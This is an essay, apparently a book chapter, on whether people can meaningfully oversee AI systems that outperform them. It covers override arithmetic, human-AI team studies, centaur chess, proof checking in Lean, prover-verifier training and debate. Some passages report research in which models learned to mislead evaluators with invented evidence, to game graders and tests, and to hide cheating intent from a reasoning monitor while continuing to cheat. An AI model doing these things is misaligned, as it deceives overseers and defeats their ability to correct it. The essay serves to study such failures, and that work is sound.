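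"Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" argues that complacency stops mattering once a system is reliable enough. On this account, the most dangerous machine works well enough for people to stop watching it but not well enough to run unwatched. An obviously flawed tool can therefore sometimes be safer than a fairly good one, because people stay alert when they use it. For high-stakes decisions, the paper generally advises against using a tool until it is significantly better than a human expert.

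This advice confuses two standards, being better than people and being nearly perfect. An automatic gearbox may meet both. But one of their examples of a system that outperformed people is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. The software was still wrong in one case out of four. Whether it matters that a lawyer stops questioning such a program depends on how many of those errors the lawyer would have caught, which can't be worked out from its lead over the experts.

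A further objection is that the rarest errors may do the most damage. Suppose a control system fails once in 100 runs and each failure costs $1,000. Engineers improve it until it fails once in 10,000 runs, but the remaining failures happen in situations nobody foresaw and cost $1 million each. The system now fails 100 times less often, but the average loss per run has risen from $10 to $100. Something like this can happen in practice because engineers remove the errors they can anticipate. Aircraft autopilots, for example, are now so sophisticated that they tend to fail only in complex situations for which nobody could have trained the pilots. Bainbridge adds that an automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which is why she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

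I think the objection refutes the idea that high reliability alone makes complacency harmless. It gives less support to the practice of overriding, because a failure that surprised the designers after months without problems will probably surprise the operator too. She would have to both recognise it and know what to do instead.

### When overriding helps

A small calculation shows how good an overseer has to be. Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as whether or not a brain scan shows bleeding. The machine is right 99% of the time and the person 90%. Their errors are independent, so a scan that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. In 1,000 cases, they would do as follows:

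| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 891 | 99 |
| **Machine wrong** | 9 | 1 |

The person and the machine disagree in 108 of 1,000 cases, and the machine is right in 99 of those, or about 92%. If the person always insisted on her own answer, she would correct 9 errors and introduce 99, and overall accuracy would fall from 99% to her own 90%.

She might do better by overriding more selectively. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that she catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides, which are her false alarms. Overriding reduces the total number of errors only if

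*f* < *hm* / (1 − *m*).

If a reviewer catches half the errors of a machine that is right 99% of the time, her overrides improve accuracy only if she wrongly overrides less than 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.5%, of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases she would correct five errors, and five wrong overrides would cancel the benefit.

Someone who is right only 90% of the time could meet this standard, but she would need to know precisely how sure she was. Before she looks at the scan, the odds are 99 to 1 in the machine's favour, so she should override it only when her own evidence favours the other answer by more than 99 to 1. Suppose the strength of her evidence follows a bell curve, as psychologists often assume in modelling such judgements. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal overseer would then correct about 30 of the machine's 100 errors and spoil about 10 of its correct answers, leaving 80 errors.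 She would have to accept the machine's answer in about 1,040 of the 1,080 cases in which she disagreed with it. If she lowered her threshold enough to catch half of the errors, she would spoil about as many correct answers as she corrected errors.

A person who can only stop the system is usually in a better position, because a needless stop tends to do less harm than a wrong decision. Suppose an uncaught error does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. If she catches half of the errors, she can stop the system up to about 50% of the times it is right before her stops do more harm than good.

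That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because with those costs an unsupervised machine that errs once in 100 cases is barely worth running. It loses about as much as people would lose by stopping it every time. Stopping it at random half the time would therefore do no harm, and any overseer who did better than chance would help. The next table shows how the tolerable rate of false alarms varies with the cost of errors and the machine's accuracy, assuming that the person catches half of the machine's errors.

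| Cost of an uncaught error | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 99% | Machine right 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless intervention | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 times as much | 56% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 times as much | Any rate | 50% | 5% |

The top row applies to overriding the system on a task where all errors are equally bad, since a mistaken override produces just another error. The lower rows apply to stopping it, as long as the stop comes in time and prevents the whole loss. That is plausible for a machine tool but not for an aircraft in flight, because, as Bainbridge notes, somebody has to stabilise the aircraft rather than shut it down.

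Each time the machine's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the overseer's false alarms must also fall to about a tenth for overriding to remain worthwhile. An override that was useful on last year's system may therefore do harm on this year's, even though the overseer is no less skilled and the button still works. This is evidence against non-interference, at least where more automation comes with greater accuracy. Stopping the system can still be worthwhile after several such improvements if its errors do enough harm.

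The calculation changes if the person has information the system lacks. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have recently had an operation that leaves marks on the scan. The tool has no access to surgical records and is wrong about 5 of the 10, half of its total errors. The radiologist knows who had the operation and is right about 9 of them. If she decides those 10 cases and leaves the rest to the tool, the total number of errors falls from 10 to 6. Her overall accuracy is the same as before, and the improvement comes from knowing which cases to decide herself. She would lose this advantage if the tool were connected to the surgical records.

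Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both are wrong as

*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + ρ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)),

where *e*ₕ and *e*ₘ are the error rates of the person and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the scan example, a correlation of only 0.2 means that both are wrong in about 7 cases out of 1,000 instead of 1. That leaves 3 machine errors for the person to catch, and the machine is right in about 97% of their disagreements. At a correlation of about 0.3, the person is wrong every time the machine is, so overriding can only do harm. Independence is close to the best that she can hope for, because even if their errors never coincided she could catch only 10 errors instead of 9.

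Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation threshold above which no confidence-weighted method of combining two judges' answers can beat the better judge. Their simple formula for this threshold is exact only when both judges are barely better than chance, so it can't be applied to a machine that is right 99% of the time. Their results don't cover discussion in which the person and the machine reach an answthat neither started with.

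### What experiments have found

Researchers have run many experiments on people working with AI. Most of the published results show that people do better with AI than without it, but not whether the AI would have done better alone, which is the harder question and the one that matters here.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

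The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the experiments test approving and overriding fairly directly.

The meta-analysis includes a study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues in which two tasks show the difference. In both tasks, participants used the same interface and saw advice from equally accurate AI.

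| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, and their combined score with the AI was four percentage points below the AI's score alone. On the birds, people using the AI's advice scored nine points higher than they did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people overseeing a superhuman system would be worst at choosing when to intervene on the tasks where the machine's lead is greatest.

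These averages are now more a historical baseline than a guide to current systems. Most of the AI in the experiments was not generative, and many participants were students or online workers rather than experienced overseers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear shortfall or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The shortfall has since reappeared in experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents for nearly all the work of a new meta-analysis, including searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by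 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain, but the pattern matches the one they had found by hand.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Without that result, nobody could tell whether the person was making the AI's results worse. An organisation that tests a new tool only by asking whether it helps its staff can't tell either, and could keep a harmful approval step for years.

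Dividing the work between people and AI seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of the two did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that other features of those experiments might explain it. New Zealand's public accident insurer planned such a division in 2018. Its software could approve simple injury claims but could not decline any, and staff decided the rest. Staff did not have to second-guess the software, and the insurer kept control by choosing which cases each would decide.

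The most important challenge to the pessimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

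Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though that estimate comes from 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. No study had compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Their account of the pattern is plausible, since an AI's explanation is hard to use until you have seen how often explanations like it are wrong.

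This would make overriding useful only in some cases, because somebody has to learn the right answer soon enough for the overseer to connect it with her decision. Radiologists can often get such feedback from later scans or surgery, but nobody can provide it for a treatment whose benefits take forty years to appear. Berger and colleagues themselves note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

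People may also learn to intervene less. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to follow the AI more closely when it outperformed them and they had informative signals to learn from. This improved their results, and in that sense gave them more effective control, but their own judgement determined fewer of the decisions.

### Human–engine teams in chess

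Chess offers a longer record of what happens to human input as machines improve. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a computer during the game. A later format, freestyle, let people use any number of programs and helpers. A team of people and chess programs, or engines, became known as a centaur.

According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), centaurs initially outperformed the best people and the best engines in a series of freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though the engines were already superhuman. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves in games from those years, with mixed results. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but their average error was slightly larger than that of computers playing alone.

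Centaurs were still slightly ahead of engines in 2014. Nickel (2014) directed a tournament with 30 entrants and reported on it in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had White, and so moved first, in 54 of those 96 games, including 20 of their 24 wins. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from preparing good openings and almost vanished when the opening gave them no edge.

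Nickel also lists the advantages and disadvantages of human involvement. People could compare engines that disagreed, decide which variations deserved longer analysis, and aim for positions that a particular opponent's engine was known to play badly. But they spent time operating the software and sometimes misread its output. In one game, a player trusted his engines' evaluation that a position was level and traded into a drawn ending. During the same few minutes, his opponent had seen on a different engine that the player had a much stronger move.

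By 2023, people could add little in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines freely. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who had just won the world championship, reports that strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. He took the title with just two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In 1996, before engines were strong enough to matter, he had won a major tournament with nine more wins than losses. He thought the main remaining hope for a human player might be slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed structure, where small advantages take a long time to show.

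If human judgement still added much, the assisted players with the best judgement should win more often than they do. This doesn't prove that engines now beat centaurs, because a draw between two assisted players doesn't show whether either engine would have done better alone.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel" because the person has fewer and fewer chances to improve on the machine's choice but can still make it worse. They add that the point at which people stop being useful depends on how the work is organised as well as on how strong the machine is.

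Shoresh found that people may have more to contribute than the tournament results suggest. He simulated teams made up of Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with a third component choosing between them. Such teams showed a high potential to beat both of their members. So human players may find some good moves that a superhuman engine misses. But in the simulation, software chose when to play those moves, and a person at the board would have to recognise when to do so herself.

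People who still make a difference in engine-assisted chess tend to do so in ways other than correcting the engine's moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study of human, centaur and engine tournaments by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, which found that ordinary chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines entered the game. Skill at selecting, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more. A player with these skills can influence every move in a game, even if they couldn't find a better move themselves.

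## Checking results that people could not have produced

The human monitor Bainbridge describes has an impossible task only if judging a decision takes the same skill as making it. If people can check results they could not have produced, their approval can still improve the work of a system that outperforms them. Whether people can check a result depends heavily on what kind of result it is.

### Finding an answer and checking it

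The number 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone could search for them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Doubling the number of digits could roughly square the number of divisions in the search, but would only about quadruple the work of checking the answer by long multiplication.

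A clever person could find the factors of 8,633 faster by noticing that it equals 93² − 4², or (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). Whoever checks the answer doesn't need to know this trick, or even that there was one. So an overseer who can't follow how a system reached a result may still be able to judge the result.

Computer scientists put questions like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" qualifies, and the evidence is 89. Most experts expect that finding the evidence must sometimes be much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this conjecture, P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine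 in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a long-standing "warmup" for the main problem.

Problems in NP provide many exceptions to Bainbridge's premise, but they make up less of ordinary work than they might seem to. Suppose a factory's computer proposes a production schedule that costs $9,800. A supervisor can add up the costs and confirm that it is under the $10,000 budget. She has no comparably quick way to confirm that no cheaper schedule exists, because NP guarantees short evidence that a cheaper schedule exists when there is one, but not that none exists when there isn't. She can therefore approve the schedule as good enough without knowing whether it is the best.

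A question also can belong to NP only if it has an exact definition of a right answer, as "Does this schedule meet every delivery date?" does and "Is this merger a good idea?" does not. "Quickly" in the definition of NP refers to a computer's time, so evidence that a machine can check in an hour may be far too long for anyone to read.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can rely on results they could not have produced. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The proof can come from any source, including a program that guesses. A small program called the kernel accepts a complete proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of logical rules.

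Lean's kernel doesn't need to be good at mathematics to check a proof, much as someone can confirm that every move in a chess game was legal without being able to play well. If the AI that wrote the proof made a mistake, the kernel will reject the faulty step, so only the kernel, the computer running it and the basic axioms have to be sound. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that experts can inspect it.

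The largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought that asking people to translate it into Lean would be hopeless, but that AI might soon manage it. AI completed the translation in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how company staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than 16 months to read them all.

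The work also exposed mistakes that human readers had missed. Most were minor, such as typos and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) avoids the problem by taking a different route. Here automation made approval more reliable, even though no one could read everything the kernel approved.

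People still have to understand what the computer has proved. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean well before anyone had a formal proof. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of the listed families or is one of 26 exceptional groups, and each family needs its own definition. If a definition were too strict for the groups on the list, the theorem would probably be false, and the kernel would reject the proof. The dangerous mistakes are those that make the theorem easier to prove. If someone defined one family so loosely that it included every group, the kernel would accept a short proof of a worthless statement.

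Van Doorn's file also contained an axiom that declares any statement to be true. He included it for a good reason, to state theorems without proving them. But anyone who used that axiom in a supposed proof could prove anything in one line. Lean can list the axioms on which a proof depends, so this is easy to catch if someone checks.

A mathematician therefore has to check only the statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms, which is much less work than reading the proof. For the classification this still takes real expertise, but Scientific American noted in 2015 that the theorem is quite simple and that only the proof is gigantic. People keep the power to set the goal, and they can delegate approval to a tool that is better at it.

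### Correct but not understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof comes with a Lean certificate. However, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

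Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, could be confident that the paper's theorem was true, but she relied on AI to understand why. She found the paper nearly impossible to read without that help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the proof used a recursive construction unlike those researchers had been studying. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for a clear version of two central claims, and it assembled them from statements scattered across the paper.

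This matters more to someone deciding what to work on next than to someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture holds. A proof often helps mathematicians because its methods apply elsewhere, and a certificate doesn't identify those methods. A true theorem may also fall short of what people wanted from it. Aaronson points to another of OpenAI's results, which shows that a certain kind of computational aid exists for every operation on a quantum computer. The paper gives no efficient method for building the aid, and many of the applications that interest him need such a method.

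Researchers also have to decide what to do about authors who don't understand their own papers. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, concluded that AI had made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Their experimental rules for the 2027 conference limit each author to five papers, make all submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains it.

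The video requirement is the most interesting rule, because it tests understanding separately from correctness. The video should run for 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must appear in it. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides, but the explanation has to reflect their own understanding. Under the STOC instructions, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so the conference could in principle turn away a correct proof of an important theorem because nobody could explain it.

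A conference exists partly so that people can ask the speaker questions. A rehearsed video is a fairly weak test of whether the speaker can answer them, since an author could learn to present an argument without being able to defend it. Reviewers also have little time to find out whether the author can defend it. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, which is about 17 for each of the 99 people on the programme committee and about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The rules allow reviewers to use AI too, as long as it supports their judgement and doesn't replace it.

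### When human judgement is the only standard

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can determine, for example, which of two research proposals deserves six months of a team's time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It treats human preferences as the correct answers, so it doesn't directly measure whether people can oversee a system that is better than they are.

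Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in two groups of two and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from the other group agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did about as well as chance.

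Models' performance on other tasks was a poor predictor of how they did on this one. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little.

The test counts every disagreement with the researchers as a mistake, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also get a low score. That is unlikely to explain these results, because reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and good judgement shouldn't depend on which proposal comes first. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question at the top of the page, which judges were instructed not to focus on.

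The researchers' agreement with one another is more relevant to human control. Before any discussion or filtering, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since they agreed on 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only among the 65 of 353 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree in the cases they find clearest. It doesn't measure accuracy, since two researchers can agree on a proposal that would fail.

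The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers might have agreed more often with a week for each proposal, but overseers of a very productive system may well have six minutes or less.

AI does much better in the same field when the result doesn't depend on opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery, each measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. People could confirm this by reading the scores,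 although the scores are only as good as the benchmarks.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), calls these "number-go-up tasks", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It recommends delegating them even to AI that people don't trust, and leaving people to decide which numbers are worth raising. People would then keep control over goals, but they would have to answer the kind of question on which the TASTE researchers often disagreed.

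Models might learn to judge research better. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a method that uses large-scale feedback from the scientific community to train models to judge and propose ideas with more impact. But these models learn from what people have rewarded in the past, so if people sometimes reward the wrong things, more training may make the problem worse.

### Training on approval

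Developers often train language models by asking people which answers they prefer and then rewarding the model for producing similar ones. If people can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can earn more approval either by giving more accurate answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If its wrong answers become persuasive enough for people to approve 64% of them, the rate rises to 77%. The model would have to answer 74% of the questions correctly to gain as much through accuracy alone. On a task beyond its ability, the model can raise its approval rate only by being more persuasive, and a developer who looks only at approval can't tell whether the model has become more accurate or more persuasive.

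In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made people more likely to approve the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs. Some models had learned to invent supporting evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

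The study is now best read as an early warning, because its evidence is weaker than it first seemed. Researchers who later reviewed the code reported on LessWrong that bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The incentive in the example above is real, but it is uncertain how strongly it affects properly trained models.

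Another remedy is to show evaluators the consequences of a model's advice before they give feedback on it. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) did this by simulating what would happen if a user followed the advice. A shopper might be pleased to hear that a television has the feature she wants, but much less pleased when she gets it home and finds that it doesn't. Models trained on this feedback helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on first impressions. The method works only where someone can simulate or observe the consequences.

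Developers increasingly use AI to grade AI, but someone still has to check the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's latest model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression and not a controlled test, but it is what one would expect if the grader's approval and the user's wishes differed.

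### What a checkable answer costs

Instead of making overseers better at checking, developers can train a system to produce answers that are easier to check. Bainbridge had argued that people can monitor a computer's decisions only if it works at a pace and by methods they can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, put a version of this to the test with school mathematics problems. Their training had four steps:

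1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much more capable model, the prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions of both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from accepting solutions that merely look good. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge in a limited time, although no person took part in the training. But people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the method helps most when developers know which kind of prover they have.

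Training the model to be checkable as well as correct made it less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". But people in a hurry made nearly twice as many errors when they judged the more accurate model's solutions as when they judged less heavily optimised ones.

Choosing a less accurate system because people can check it is worthwhile only if reviewers correct enough of its errors. Suppose the more accurate system is wrong in 5% of cases and nobody can check it, while the checkable one is wrong in 15%. If reviewers find and correct 60% of the checkable system's errors and never spoil a right answer, 6% of its final answers will be wrong, which is still slightly worse than using the first system unchecked. Reviewers have to correct more than two-thirds of the errors for the checkable system to be more accurate.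 If the first system were wrong in only 1% of cases, they would have to correct more than 93%.

An organisation might still prefer the checkable system, because the reviewers' records would show what kinds of mistakes it makes. The organisation would have no such records for the other system, and might not even know that its error rate was 5%. But keeping effective approval has required a greater sacrifice as performance has improved, which non-interference rules out.

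To avoid the legibility tax, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the job between two models. The first is trained only for accuracy, and the second then learns to rewrite the first model's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. Formal proof in Lean is similar because a mathematician or an AI can find an argument by any means and translate it afterwards. Both approaches work only if a checkable argument exists. If a system recommends a drug because of a faint pattern across a million patients, there may be no short chain of reasoning for the second model to write down.

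Developers can also damage legibility by pushing for it too directly. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor that read a model's written reasoning could often catch the model cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. They recommend against training the reasoning directly, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or less well-behaved.

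### Is checking generally easier?

Two alignment researchers disagree about how often checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier in most fields, including research. If so, people could hand much difficult research to AI and only judge the results. John Wentworth replied later that year with a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*.

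Everyday experience seems to support Christiano's view. People who couldn't build a telephone can tell whether a call has gone through, and editors improve books they couldn't have written. Besides looking at the finished product, a judge can ask for reasons, run a test, compare rival answers or pay someone else to look for faults.

A standard result in computing supports Wentworth's view. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Judging someone else's program can therefore be much harder than writing one's own. A buyer could avoid this problem by accepting only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times, since these are certain to stop. But this rule would also exclude some useful programs, which is another form of legibility tax.

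Wentworth's best-known practical example is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools the air in front of it and blows hot air out of the window, but warm air leaks into the building to replace what it blows out. Buyers can feel the cold air but don't know that there is anything else to check, and many give the machine high ratings without realising that a model with two hoses would largely avoid the leak. Christiano disputed how serious the flaw is, and thought that buyers might reasonably prefer a cheaper machine that is simpler to install.

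The disagreement is partly about who chooses the thing to be judged. A telephone maker can't easily hide that calls don't go through, so an ordinary customer's test is enough. But if a producer has adapted its work to pass a particular test, the remaining faults will tend to be the ones the test misses. Christiano's claim is most convincing when the judge can choose new tests or demand evidence in a form she specifies, and Wentworth's is most convincing when she has to accept the work in whatever form it arrives. Lean strongly supports Christiano's claim because its kernel applies the same rules however hard the producer has tried to get past them.

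Many tasks include some work that people can check and some that they can't. An AI that designs a bridge could supply calculations showing that it will carry a given load, and an engineer could check them with software she trusts. But the right load depends on a forecast of traffic in fifty years, which she has no comparable way to test. She could ask for the assumptions behind the forecast, or have a second AI system argue against the first, a method known as debate. Failing that, she could build in a large margin of safety, which would make the bridge cost more but make its safety depend less on the forecast.

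## Using AI systems to help people oversee stronger ones

An engineer who can't test a fifty-year traffic forecast might judge it better if a second AI system pointed out its weakest assumptions. Such methods belong to a field called scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where one of their main concerns was how much human attention oversight requires. In their example, people judge a cleaning robot by evaluating its work in detail, but they can't do so every time. The robot might learn that asking someone "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed evaluation well, and that checking for visible dirt predicts it with less effort.

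*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from overseers' limited time to their limited ability. It defines scalable oversight as supervising a system that may be better than people at most of what a job requires. Hiring more inspectors would help with the robot but not with such a system. Researchers in the field are betting that machines can raise an overseer's effective competence, meaning how well she judges with their help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would make it easier for the boss to find out which projects are good.

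Bowman and colleagues tested the idea with a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model outperforms ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results. The first trial was a simplified version that used answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable assistant to help them answer specialist exam questions and questions about stories they had no time to read in full. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

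This result is better than most in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, where people usually made a stronger machine's results worse. The assistant had absorbed many facts but was probably poor at combining them, which left the participants something to add. They would have less to add to a system that was better at both. The trial also had only five people on each task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided.

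### Debate

The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out as a game:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. Training rewards each system for winning, so one system's gain is the other's loss.

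Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything in favour of each place, and she doesn't need to have thought of passports herself. The method relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

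Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem that models the judge as a computer program running in polynomial time. If only one system presents evidence, this judge can settle the questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable evidence. If a second system argues against the first, the judge can settle a wider range of questions. The factory supervisor in the earlier example had no quick way to confirm that no cheaper schedule existed. In a debate, the opponent could win by producing a cheaper one, so a strong opponent's failure to do so is evidence that there isn't one.

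With enough turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. For example, suppose one debater claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. It must also state how many are below 500 and how many above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of its figures must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The debater must then split that half the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes below a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

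The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always applies the rules correctly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases in much easier classes of problems. When an AI seems to solve such problems, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that arise in practice, and the theory doesn't explain how it would learn the right ones. I think the objection is fair, because the theorem shows that a weak judge can in principle exploit a disagreement between strong experts, but not that training will produce experts who argue as required.

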